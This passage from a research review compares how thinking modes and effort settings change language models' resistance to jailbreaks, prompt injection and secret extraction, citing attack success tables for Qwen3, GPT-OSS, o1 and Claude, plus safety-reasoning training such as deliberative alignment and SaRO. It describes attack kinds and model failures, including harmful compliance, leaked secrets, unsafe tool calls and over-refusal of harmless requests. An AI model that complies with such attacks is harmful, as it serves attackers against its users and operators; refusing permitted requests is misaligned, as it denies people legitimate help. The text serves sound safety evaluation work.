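In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the cleanest test under attack. They sent 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to three Qwen3 models and used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, to judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
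| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

With this many prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gaps at 8B and 32B. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap as large as the one at 14B would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The size of the 32B gap is less certain, because in the paper's main experiments the 32B model with thinking on gave harmful answers to 35.2% of a random sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts, 6 points lower than in this test.

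Some evidence suggests that judges of this kind can assess reasoning models' responses. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automated judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. A Llama Guard model agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a method that searches for refusal phrases. However, all the responses were generated with thinking on, so the comparison can't show whether the judge makes the same errors when thinking is off.

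Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, used four kinds of attack on the AdvBench and HarmBench requests. These are the attack success rates (ASR) on AdvBench, with thinking off first and thinking on second:

| Kind of attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 73.3 → 90.2 | 5.6 → 33.3 | 1.0 → 6.2 | 0.8 → 9.2 |
| Example of compliance | 95.0 → 97.3 | 75.6 → 55.2 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 3.3 |
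| Automated search | 82.9 → 97.1 | 91.9 → 98.1 | 49.2 → 70.8 | 22.9 → 40.2 |
| Text posing as the model's own output | 78.7 → 82.7 | 10.8 → 13.1 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.4 → 2.1 |

Thinking raised the ASR in 15 of these 16 comparisons. The exception was the 1.7B model, which resisted examples of compliance much better with thinking on. Results on HarmBench were similar, with 14 increases, one decrease and one tie. But the HarmBench ASRs for the automated-search attack are almost identical to those on AdvBench at all four model sizes, even though the two collections contain different requests and differ in size. This looks like an error in the paper, so the HarmBench figures for that attack are best ignored.

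Yang counted a response as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful. On 1,440 responses with human labels, almost all of those flagged this way were harmful. However, the judges' instructions include a sample harmful answer that contains a reasoning trace, so the judges probably scored traces as well as answers. That would make thinking look more dangerous than if they had scored only the answers.

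The paper also tests two commercial models that let users switch thinking on and off, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. Thinking raised the ASR in 12 of 16 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two. These results are weaker evidence. Each comparison seems, from the published percentages, to have used only about 110 to 120 prompts, so chance could explain both decreases. The prompts had already worked on open models, and if most of those successes came from models that were thinking, the selection would favour attacks that work on thinking models. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company uses the same weights for both settings.

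The largest gaps come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They combined the 520 AdvBench requests with six older jailbreaks, mostly role-play and instructions not to refuse, for 3,120 prompts in all. Their safe rates, converted here to unsafe rates, are as follows:

| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
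|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench, plain requests | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench, jailbreaks | 24.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench, jailbreaks | 35.7% | 58.1% |
| Pangu-7B, AdvBench, plain requests | 0.2% | 25.0% |
| Pangu-7B, AdvBench, jailbreaks | 15.7% | 57.9% |

The paper lists Huawei's Pangu as two models, one with thinking and one without. Pangu here is probably openPangu-7B, which the survey of 32 models tested as a hybrid.

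With thinking on, the judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled 25.0% of Pangu's responses to plain requests unsafe but also counted 86.2% as refusals. These add up to 111.2%, so at least 11.2% of the responses must have received both labels. The most likely reason is that Qwen3Guard read the reasoning traces and flagged harmful material in responses that ended in a refusal. Two standard models also had some overlap, but it was under 3%. Nearly half of Pangu's apparent failures on plain requests may therefore have been refusals, and unsafe traces may have inflated the Qwen3-8B figures too.

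Wang and colleagues also found that much of the difference disappeared when a system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation, described the model as a safe and harmless assistant. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's ASR on AdvBench fell from 24.4% to 1.2% with thinking off and from 48.0% to 9.2% with thinking on. Adding three examples of refusals to the prompt made the model less safe again, especially with thinking on, where ASR rose to 22.4%. The harm from thinking therefore depends partly on the model's other instructions, and tests without a system prompt may overstate it for products that use one.

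All four of these studies include Qwen3-8B, which makes it possible to compare their estimates for one model:

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Text scored | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues, plain requests | Answer | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, WildJailbreak | Answer | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Yang, average of four attacks on AdvBench | Probably trace and answer | 6.1% | 13.7% | +7.6 |
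| Wang and colleagues, six attacks on AdvBench | Probably trace and answer | 24.4% | 48.0% | +23.6 |

The two smallest differences come from the studies that scored only the model's final answers. The studies also used different prompts and judges, so scoring may not be the only reason. But the differences are all in the same direction, and the answer-only results are the better guide to how thinking changes the way the model finally responds.

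### Results that favour thinking

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, reached a different conclusion about mid-sized models. They used 1,128 harmful requests, split evenly across six topics and three levels of severity. GPT-4o graded how harmful each answer was and how easily someone could carry it out, both on a scale from 0 to 3. A separate check searched for standard refusal phrases.

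With thinking on, the mid-sized Qwen3 models gave less harmful and less practical answers and refused more often. The smallest model (0.6B) and the largest (235B) became riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency to treat harmful requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. This plausibly describes the behaviour, but one model of that size isn't enough to establish that size is the cause.

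This is hard to reconcile with the increases that Latif and colleagues found at 4B and 8B, or that Mao and colleagues found from 8B to 32B. Thinking may make unsafe answers more common but less severe on average, though that wouldn't explain why refusals increased. The phrase search may explain part of it, because it misses refusals made by changing the subject, and thinking might make refusals more explicit. The requests could also be responsible. Scoring one set of responses by both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

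The survey of 32 models found that GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air resisted the jailbreak techniques it tested slightly better with thinking on. This is some evidence from outside the Qwen3 family that thinking helps.

Young found a much larger effect when testing two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful requests against Kimi K2 but only 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters, but they are separate models and may have different weights. As with the other same-family pairs, different safety training could explain the improvement.

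DeepSeek V3.1 both generated the attacks and acted as the judge in that test. It agreed with Llama Guard 3 on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the 55-point gap is probably too large for judging errors to explain. The gap is good evidence that a reasoning model can resist a persistent attacker far better than a closely related standard model, but it can't show that the reasoning is responsible.

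### Removing or extending the thinking in R1

DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it have no thinking-off mode, but anyone who runs them can control how their traces begin and end. Jiang and colleagues used this to compare the normal behaviour of R1 models with three other conditions, on requests from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak:

- No thinking: the trace is empty, so the model has to answer at once.
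- Brief thinking: the trace is one short sentence to the effect that the model can answer without much thought.
- Extended thinking: whenever the model tries to end its trace, the software makes it continue, sometimes after adding a word such as "Wait". This goes on until the software has blocked ten endings or the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

All three conditions made the models safer than they were with normal thinking, and removing thinking worked best. Since both removing and extending thinking improved safety, the results don't fit a simple rule that more thinking makes models safer or less safe.

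The team suggests that the models have a strong "instinct" for safety, which they follow when they can't reason their way into an unsafe answer. With extended thinking, they may have time to review a harmful line of reasoning and reject it. On this account, normal thinking is the worst of the four because it is long enough to plan an answer but often too short to reconsider it.

Part of the benefit of switching thinking off may come from the scoring. When the team judged traces and answers separately under normal thinking, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses and 8.1% of WildJailbreak responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. If unsafe traces count as failures, an empty trace removes these failures from the score. That alone would lower the unsafe rate from 58.9% to 36.5% on StrongREJECT and from 51.1% to 43.0% on WildJailbreak, even if the answers stayed the same.

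The same explanation can't account for the benefit of extended thinking, because a longer trace gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful. This makes the benefit the more surprising of the two results, but it doesn't prove that the extra length helped. A word such as "Wait" prompts the model to question what it has just written, so the method may increase self-reflection as well as length. Extending the trace with neutral filler would help separate the two effects.

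The brief-thinking result also suggests that the content of a trace matters. The models became safer even though the fixed sentence, if anything, encourages them to answer. The sentence may have worked mainly by replacing a trace in which the model would have started planning how to help.

### Why thinking off is not a standard model

Switching thinking off in a hybrid model doesn't turn it into a standard model. The gap between a reasoning model and a standard one has two parts:

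reasoning model − standard model = (hybrid on − hybrid off) + (hybrid off − standard model)

The switch measures only the first part, and the second can be larger and point the other way. Wang and colleagues ran their AdvBench jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older standard model from the same developer as Qwen3-8B. Its ASR was 64.6%, so for these two models the sum is

48.0 − 64.6 = (48.0 − 24.4) + (24.4 − 64.6)

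−16.6 = 23.6 − 40.2

Qwen3-8B was much easier to jailbreak with thinking on than off, but even with thinking on, it was harder to jailbreak than the older standard model. Of the two, the reasoning model is therefore the better choice for resisting these attacks, preferably with thinking off.

On plain requests, differences other than thinking can make a reasoning model less safe than a standard one. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same prompts as the Qwen3 models, and 154 of its 1,636 answers (9.4%) were unsafe. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unsafe rate was 31.7% with thinking off and 40.8% with it on. Thinking accounted for only 9.1 points of the 31.4-point gap between the reasoning model and the standard one. The other 22.3 points could come from anything else that changed between the two generations.

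Yang's results also suggest that training can matter more than thinking itself. Besides the hybrid models, the paper compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 8B Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The average ASR over the same four attacks on AdvBench was 0.1% for the standard model and 42.6% for the distilled one. Switching thinking on in Qwen3-8B raised the average by only 7.6 points. The distilled model's higher ASR is probably due in large part to DeepSeek building it from a Llama base model that had not learned to refuse.

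A model can also reason with thinking switched off. It has learned to work through problems step by step, and without a separate trace it may do so in its answer. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did this when the survey team forced it to answer directly. Both runs then contain some reasoning, so the measured difference is probably smaller than the full effect of reasoning, whether reasoning helps or hurts. Testers could check for this by counting how often thinking-off answers contain self-corrections and by comparing their length with a standard model's answers.

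Another problem is that a hybrid model can learn to refuse differently in each mode, because the chat format indicates which mode it is in even though the weights are the same. If a developer trained the model on more refusals with thinking off than with thinking on, it would be safer with thinking off even if reasoning itself had no effect. The R1 experiment partly avoids this problem, because those models never had a separate thinking-off mode to train. But an empty trace is an unusual input for them, so the results may not apply to models trained to answer without reasoning.

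Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen3 hybrids that Alibaba released together in April 2025. Several studies of Qwen3-8B can measure that model well, but they add little evidence about other developers' models. In the few tests outside the Qwen3 family, thinking sometimes improved resistance to jailbreaks and sometimes weakened it. It is fairly well established that thinking weakens resistance in Qwen3, but there is no good reason to expect the same from a model whose developer trained it to use its reasoning trace for safety.

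## Does longer thinking help?

Developers who have chosen a reasoning model still have to decide how long to let it think. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, lists the thinking settings available commercially in November 2026. They range from none to max for OpenAI's reasoning models and from low to max for Claude, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have three levels and default to the highest. Researchers can therefore vary one model's thinking time and measure its attack success rate (ASR) at several settings.

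Longer thinking often helps a model follow an explicit rule under attack. The evidence on harmful requests is mixed, and longer thinking can hurt if the attacker can read the reasoning trace.

Giving a model a larger thinking budget doesn't always make it think longer. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a thinking budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. On its first programs, the model used a median of 17,800 thinking tokens per session with the larger budget and 18,600 with the smaller one, because single requests rarely came near either limit. By contrast, in *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with employment law, Claude Sonnet's traces roughly tripled in length between low and high effort. A safety study that finds no effect from an effort setting should therefore report how long the traces were.

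### OpenAI's experiments with o1

The claim that longer thinking protects models comes largely from OpenAI. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of requested reasoning effort, without training them against the attacks it used.

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Other tasks were closer to ordinary use:

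| Task | Attacker's goal | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | A particular wrong answer | Attack success fell, often toward zero |
| Clear-cut rules from OpenAI's specification for its models | A broken rule | Attack success fell |
| Questions about a web page with planted instructions | A particular word as the answer | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
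| 60 harmful requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks | Harmful help | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests that an attacking model could rewrite | Harmful help | Little sign of improvement |
| Misleading images | A wrong label | Accuracy generally rose |

On the mathematics problems, the team filled the marked block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended to zero as the model thought longer. The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a little extra thinking at first helped the attack, probably because a model that barely reasoned couldn't carry out the instruction.

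The team also tried an attack that directly optimizes the numerical representation of the input, which requires access to the model's weights. More thinking also helped against this attack in nearly all tasks, but a large enough attack still worked well at the thinking levels tested.

To score the 35 known jailbreaks, the team averaged the worst 10% of responses to each harmful request, roughly those from the three or four most damaging jailbreaks. An improvement in this score therefore can't come only from jailbreaks that were already weak.

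Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five thinking levels without knowing which level they faced. They looked for prompts that made the model produce sexual, illicit, extremist or self-harm content that violated OpenAI's policies. For each level they collected 20 successful prompts, which the researchers tried on the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
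|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers succeeded in about one attempt in 11 at the lowest thinking level and one in 23 at the highest. This is a useful gain, but the success rate is still far from zero. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the differences between the middle levels mean little.

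The results for prompts from other levels probably exaggerate the benefit of longer thinking. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had jailbroken levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had jailbroken levels 1 to 4. If prompts that jailbreak a longer-thinking model tend to be stronger, level 1 had the harder test.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that, at every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most thinking than on responses with a typical amount. A long trace is therefore not in itself a sign of safety. This doesn't contradict their main result, because confusing prompts may cause both long traces and failures. Some attacks also made the models, especially o1-mini, think less, which weakened their resistance.

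### Why clear-cut tasks gain more

In the mathematics task, the model can work out what it should do, and extra time gives it more chances to notice a conflict in the prompt. In one trace, it considered answering 42, then noticed that the examples were inside the block it had been told to ignore. It calculated 66 × 53 instead and correctly answered 3,498.

It can be hard to decide whether a request is harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time can help the model apply a clear policy, but it can't supply a rule that the policy leaves out.

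The attacking model exploited this difference. It often began by removing the harmful purpose from a request, which could leave a question that OpenAI's policy allowed the target model to answer. The grader still compared the answer with the original harmful request and could count it as a successful attack. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to this mismatch.

A simple formula shows how disputed cases limit the benefit:

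measured ASR = d + (1 − d) × e

Suppose that on 20% of prompts, the grader counts an answer as a successful attack even though the model's policy allows it. If longer thinking cuts the share of the remaining prompts on which the model violates its policy from 30% to 1%, the measured attack success rate falls from 44% to 20.8%. Even if longer thinking eliminated these violations, the measured rate would still be 20%.

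The results for known jailbreaks fit this explanation. In those tests, the researchers kept only requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies, and longer thinking helped. But they give only examples of the ambiguity and don't report how many successful attacks were disputed. And an attacker who gets useful information by making a request look innocent may have succeeded in practice, even if the model followed its policy.

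### Open models made to think longer

The OpenAI paper gives little detail about how the team changed thinking time, and outsiders can't normally read o1's raw traces. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) therefore used open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, R1-distilled and Phi-4 models.

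The thinking budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a reasoning trace reached its budget, the software ended it and prompted the model for a final answer. When a model began to end its reasoning early, the software made it continue, much as in Jiang and colleagues' test of extended thinking.

The team used 500 prompt-injection cases, in which the material to be processed contained an unrelated instruction, and 570 attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions. It also used 450 plain harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The approximate figures below convert the published resistance rates to attack success rates:

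| Test and text scored | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, answer | QwQ-32B | 65% | 25% |
| Secret extraction, answer | QwQ-32B | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful requests, answer | Qwen3-8B | 30% | 30% |
| Prompt injection, trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10% | Over 80% |

Most models, judged by their answers, resisted prompt injection and extraction better with more thinking, but they refused harmful requests about as often. The refusal test used 450 requests and had an attack success rate near 30%, so its sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way and it could have missed a small effect. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that R1 models became safer with more thinking.

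Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity limits how much longer thinking helps with harmful requests. Another possible explanation is that longer thinking helps mainly when the prompt states the rule the model should follow. The injection and extraction prompts in their experiment stated the rule, while the harmful requests came with no rule and left the model to rely on its training. Adding a written safety policy to the harmful requests would test this explanation.

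The results reversed when the team scored the reasoning traces instead of the answers. As the reasoning budget grew, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's resistance to secret extraction fell by about 60%, and the models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

The harm from unsafe content in a reasoning trace depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret or harmful instructions gets them if they appear in a visible trace, even if the final answer leaves them out. But prompt injection usually aims to change what the model does, so a trace that repeats the planted instruction may do no damage if the model then ignores it.

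Hiding the trace doesn't remove every risk, because some reasoning models can use tools while they think, and a mistake in the trace can become an action before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 750 injection cases. Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to making unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no built-in ability to use tools during reasoning, so this is only preliminary evidence about products that have it.

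### The probability argument in each direction

Suppose a model starts out inclined to comply with a harmful request, and each reasoning step gives it a chance c of recognizing the harm and refusing. If the chances are independent and a refusal is final, the probability that it still complies after n steps is

(1 − c)^n

When c is 5%, the model complies 60% of the time after 10 steps and 8% of the time after 50. Under these assumptions, longer thinking always helps.

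The argument against longer thinking uses almost the same mathematics. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, whatever came before it. Wu and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe token in a trace of L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.01%, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. If any unsafe token in the trace counts as a failure, the model can't undo that failure by refusing later.

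Both arguments make strong assumptions. The protective one assumes that later steps reassess the request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models tend to lean toward refusal or compliance early in the trace and stay on that course as they continue thinking. If so, c may fall close to zero after the opening steps. *RAPO* (2026) argues that traces with too few safety judgements can fail on attack prompts, which suggests that extra tokens help only if the model uses some of them to assess the request.

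The opposing argument holds only if the risk continues throughout the trace, and once a model has decided to refuse, the remaining tokens may carry almost no risk. Even if the risk isn't constant, extending the same trace can't lower the chance that it contains unsafe text somewhere. But a model on a higher effort setting may write a different trace from the beginning, which could be safer.

Neither formula allows a model to change its mind more than once. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes revise correct intermediate answers into wrong ones, and something similar could happen to refusals. Let r be the chance per step that a model moves from refusing to complying. If c and r stay constant and only the final answer counts, then

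ASR after n steps = r/(c + r) + [starting ASR − r/(c + r)] × (1 − c − r)^n

With c at 5% and r at 1%, the ASR moves toward 16.7%. An ASR that starts at 50% falls to about 35% after 10 steps, while one that starts at 5% rises to about 10%. Longer thinking could therefore protect a model against a strong jailbreak while weakening its refusals of plain requests. These values are illustrative, and testing this possibility would require estimates of c and r for real models.

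### Attack success by effort setting

Few published studies from 2026 measure ASR at several effort settings. In the most informative, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of 100 AdvBench requests. In each version, the model had to infer the harmful aim from scattered information. Some tests also included long stretches of unrelated text.

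These are the attack success rates for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, converted from the published safety rates:

| Model and length of the prompt's added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, none | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, about 64,000 tokens | 88% | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, about 16,000 tokens | 93% | 40% | 24% |

By the study's design, each rate should cover 300 prompts based on only 100 distinct requests. The differences between low and high effort are much too large for sampling error to explain. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so some responses counted as safe may have given partial help.

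The reasoning traces may explain why effort mattered. GPT-OSS-20B's average trace length rose from 311 characters at low effort to 3,884 at high effort. The model pieced the request together but failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share in which it recognized the harm but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the request and judging it may draw on the same limited amount of thinking.

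Longer thinking is unusually likely to help in this test because the harm is hard to spot. GPT-OSS was also trained to apply safety rules in its reasoning traces, so models without that training might benefit less. When the harmful request appeared openly in the prompt, both models were already safe at least 98% of the time at their standard settings, which left little room for improvement.

Tests of other attacks show no such benefit. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that its two strongest attacks on GPT-OSS succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested its attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 HarmBench prompts and found that it worked best at low effort, the middle of the three settings.

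Anthropic has published some comparisons with thinking on and off, but they measure prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. VentureBeat, citing the company's May 2026 system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 0.5% of attempts with thinking on and none with it off, across 129 test environments and with Anthropic's safeguards active in both cases. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party digest of another Anthropic card, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in computer-use tests succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% without it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% with thinking and 0.39% without. These differences are small, and the rate was lower with thinking only for Sonnet 4.6.

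OpenAI's recent reports contain little about how thinking time affects jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that it shows performance across effort levels, but its discussion of jailbreaks covers the attacker's budget instead. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and it credits new safety training for the improved resistance.

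OpenAI ran safety tests for the August update described in *GPT-5.6* (2026) at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover most use. It tested capabilities at maximum effort to find the limit of what the models could do. The safety scores therefore don't show how well the models resist jailbreaks at maximum effort, where a successful attacker might get the most capable help.

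## Training that adds or removes safety reasoning

Developers can change what a reasoning model thinks about as well as how long it thinks. Some researchers train models to reason about safety rules before answering. Others have found that training on harmless mathematics and code can remove refusals a model had already learned. Both groups choose what to change, so their results are good evidence about causes.

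The results suggest that reasoning protects a model mainly when its training included reasoning about safety. In the best-controlled experiment, two copies of one base model learned from the same safety prompts, and the copy that also learned to write safety reasoning was harder to jailbreak. Training on general reasoning weakened refusals, though as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning could largely prevent this. Even models with safety reasoning often comply when they have to infer the harmful goal.

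### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024, as the safety training for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) summarizes the paper behind it, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024). They argue that standard models fall for jailbreaks partly because they have to respond at once, and partly because they never see the safety rules. In older methods, developers use written rules only to label training examples, and the model has to guess the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the text of the rules, in five steps:

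1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It collects prompts sorted by safety category. For each one, it puts the relevant rules in the system prompt, and the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. A judge model that can see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts.
4. It fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers. The rules no longer appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall them in its trace.
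5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new responses against the rules, and the model learns to produce responses that score well.

People write neither the traces nor the answers, which makes the method cheap to extend to new rules.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 a request in a simple cipher, with instructions meant to make the model comply. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the request, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, works through the policy and decides to refuse. Maple and colleagues described how the ability to decode a request can make a model more vulnerable, but in this example it let o1 check the request against its rules.

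In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared the new models with GPT-4o, its leading standard model at the time. The published scores convert to these failure rates:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, standard requests | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers, harder requests | 28.7% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe answers, toxic real conversations | 5.5% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
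| Unsafe answers, text with images | 1% | 4% | Not tested |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7.6% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, text with images | 52% | 4% | Not tested |

OpenAI also tested the o1 models and GPT-4o on four sets of jailbreaks: three drawn from real ChatGPT use, public examples, and human testers, plus StrongREJECT. The o1 models resisted the jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT, where the score counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request.

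OpenAI says o1 gives fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. The text results support this. With images, o1 gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-4o but refused far fewer harmless requests, which is a very favourable trade-off.

These results were good evidence that OpenAI's first reasoning models resisted known jailbreaks better than its best standard model. They don't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. For example, OpenAI also trained o1 to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over developers' and developers' over users'. In one test, a system message told the models to act as a mathematics tutor and not to reveal an answer, and a user tried to trick them into revealing it. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time and o1 95%. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o when a system message told the models not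 to output a certain phrase and a developer message tried to trick them into it. It withheld the phrase 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of their method to see what each contributed. They report that fine-tuning on the traces gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning. This finding doesn't show how well a standard model would do after learning the same rules.

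The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well against the jailbreaks OpenAI tried, but pointed out that those jailbreaks were essentially designed for models without it. He expected attackers to develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning, and researchers have since published such attacks. The training also doesn't remove everything a model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models.

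### The same base model with and without safety reasoning

The studies of same-family pairs lacked a control copy of the model trained on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces. Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) came close to supplying one in *SaRO*. They trained one copy each of two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, on 8,000 general examples and 2,505 safety examples that contained only prompts and answers. They trained another copy of each on a version of this set in which GPT-4o had written a reasoning trace for every prompt. In each trace, GPT-4o restates the request, checks it against safety policies, and then reviews and corrects its reasoning.

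The team then used preference training on the second copy, favoring the trace in each pair that raised safety concerns earlier. The model learned to raise them before it had planned an answer.

| Base model and training | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, automated search | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, answers only | 2.6% | 39.8% | 76.8% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
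| Llama-3-8B, traces and answers | 1.7% | 23.4% | 35.2% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, with preference training on traces | 0.3% | 13.8% | 27.8% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, answers only | 1.4% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 9.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, traces and answers | 1.2% | 27.2% | 43.9% | 3.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, with preference training on traces | 0.5% | 13.3% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 51.8% |

The traces made little difference on plain harmful requests, because training on answers alone had already taught both models to refuse them. The traces helped much more against jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of the automated search by more than half for Llama and by a quarter for Qwen. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so a general readiness to refuse can't explain the improvement.

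Preference training without traces lowered the rates under automated search much less, from 76.8% to 69.6% for Llama and from 58.8% to 55.7% for Qwen. But that training used different preference data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the first two rows for each model.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GPT-4o wrote answers as well as traces for the reasoning version, so the general answers in the two sets may differ. On Salad-Bench, another collection of jailbreaks, adding traces slightly raised Llama's ASR, from 13.6% to 14.4%. The reasoning versions also wrote more than two and a half times as many tokens on ordinary conversations (431 against 154 for Llama). Keeping only the shortest of five sampled traces when building the training set cut this to 255 tokens but raised the ASR on WildJailbreak by about 4.5 points.

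Ordinary safety training can make a standard model more resistant than either version. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a standard model from the same base, had an ASR of 4.0% on WildJailbreak and 6.0% under automated search, both well below the best results in the table. But it refused 15.9% of harmless requests, about twice as many as the reasoning version. Meta presumably used much more safety data, so safety reasoning still looks like an efficient way to use a small amount of data.

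Mou and colleagues also tested whether prompting could replace the training. They told standard models to reason about safety policy before answering, using the instructions that had generated the training traces. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this changed the ASR by about a percentage point or less and raised over-refusal from 15.9% to 22.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the ASR under automated search from 47.7% to 61.5%. A model that hasn't been trained to reason about safety may do it badly, or its reasoning may lead it to answer the harmful request.

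In another experiment, the team gave four base models without safety training the harmful requests along with traces from the safety-trained Llama model. The base models responded harmfully every time without a trace, but with one they did so on 1% to 6% of plain requests and 8% to 20% of WildJailbreak prompts. This shows that the text of a trace can steer even a model with no safety training toward a refusal.

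Many of these traces probably already contained the conclusion that the model should refuse, which left little for the base model to work out and makes the result less surprising. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the baseline of 100% suggests that the prompts or their format were unusual. In the main experiment, the untrained Qwen2-7B gave harmful responses to only 21% of plain requests.

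A related approach, answer-then-check training, teaches a model to draft an answer in its trace, judge whether the draft is safe, and only then reply. Scoring that includes the trace would penalize this method heavily, since the draft may be harmful even when the model withholds it.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

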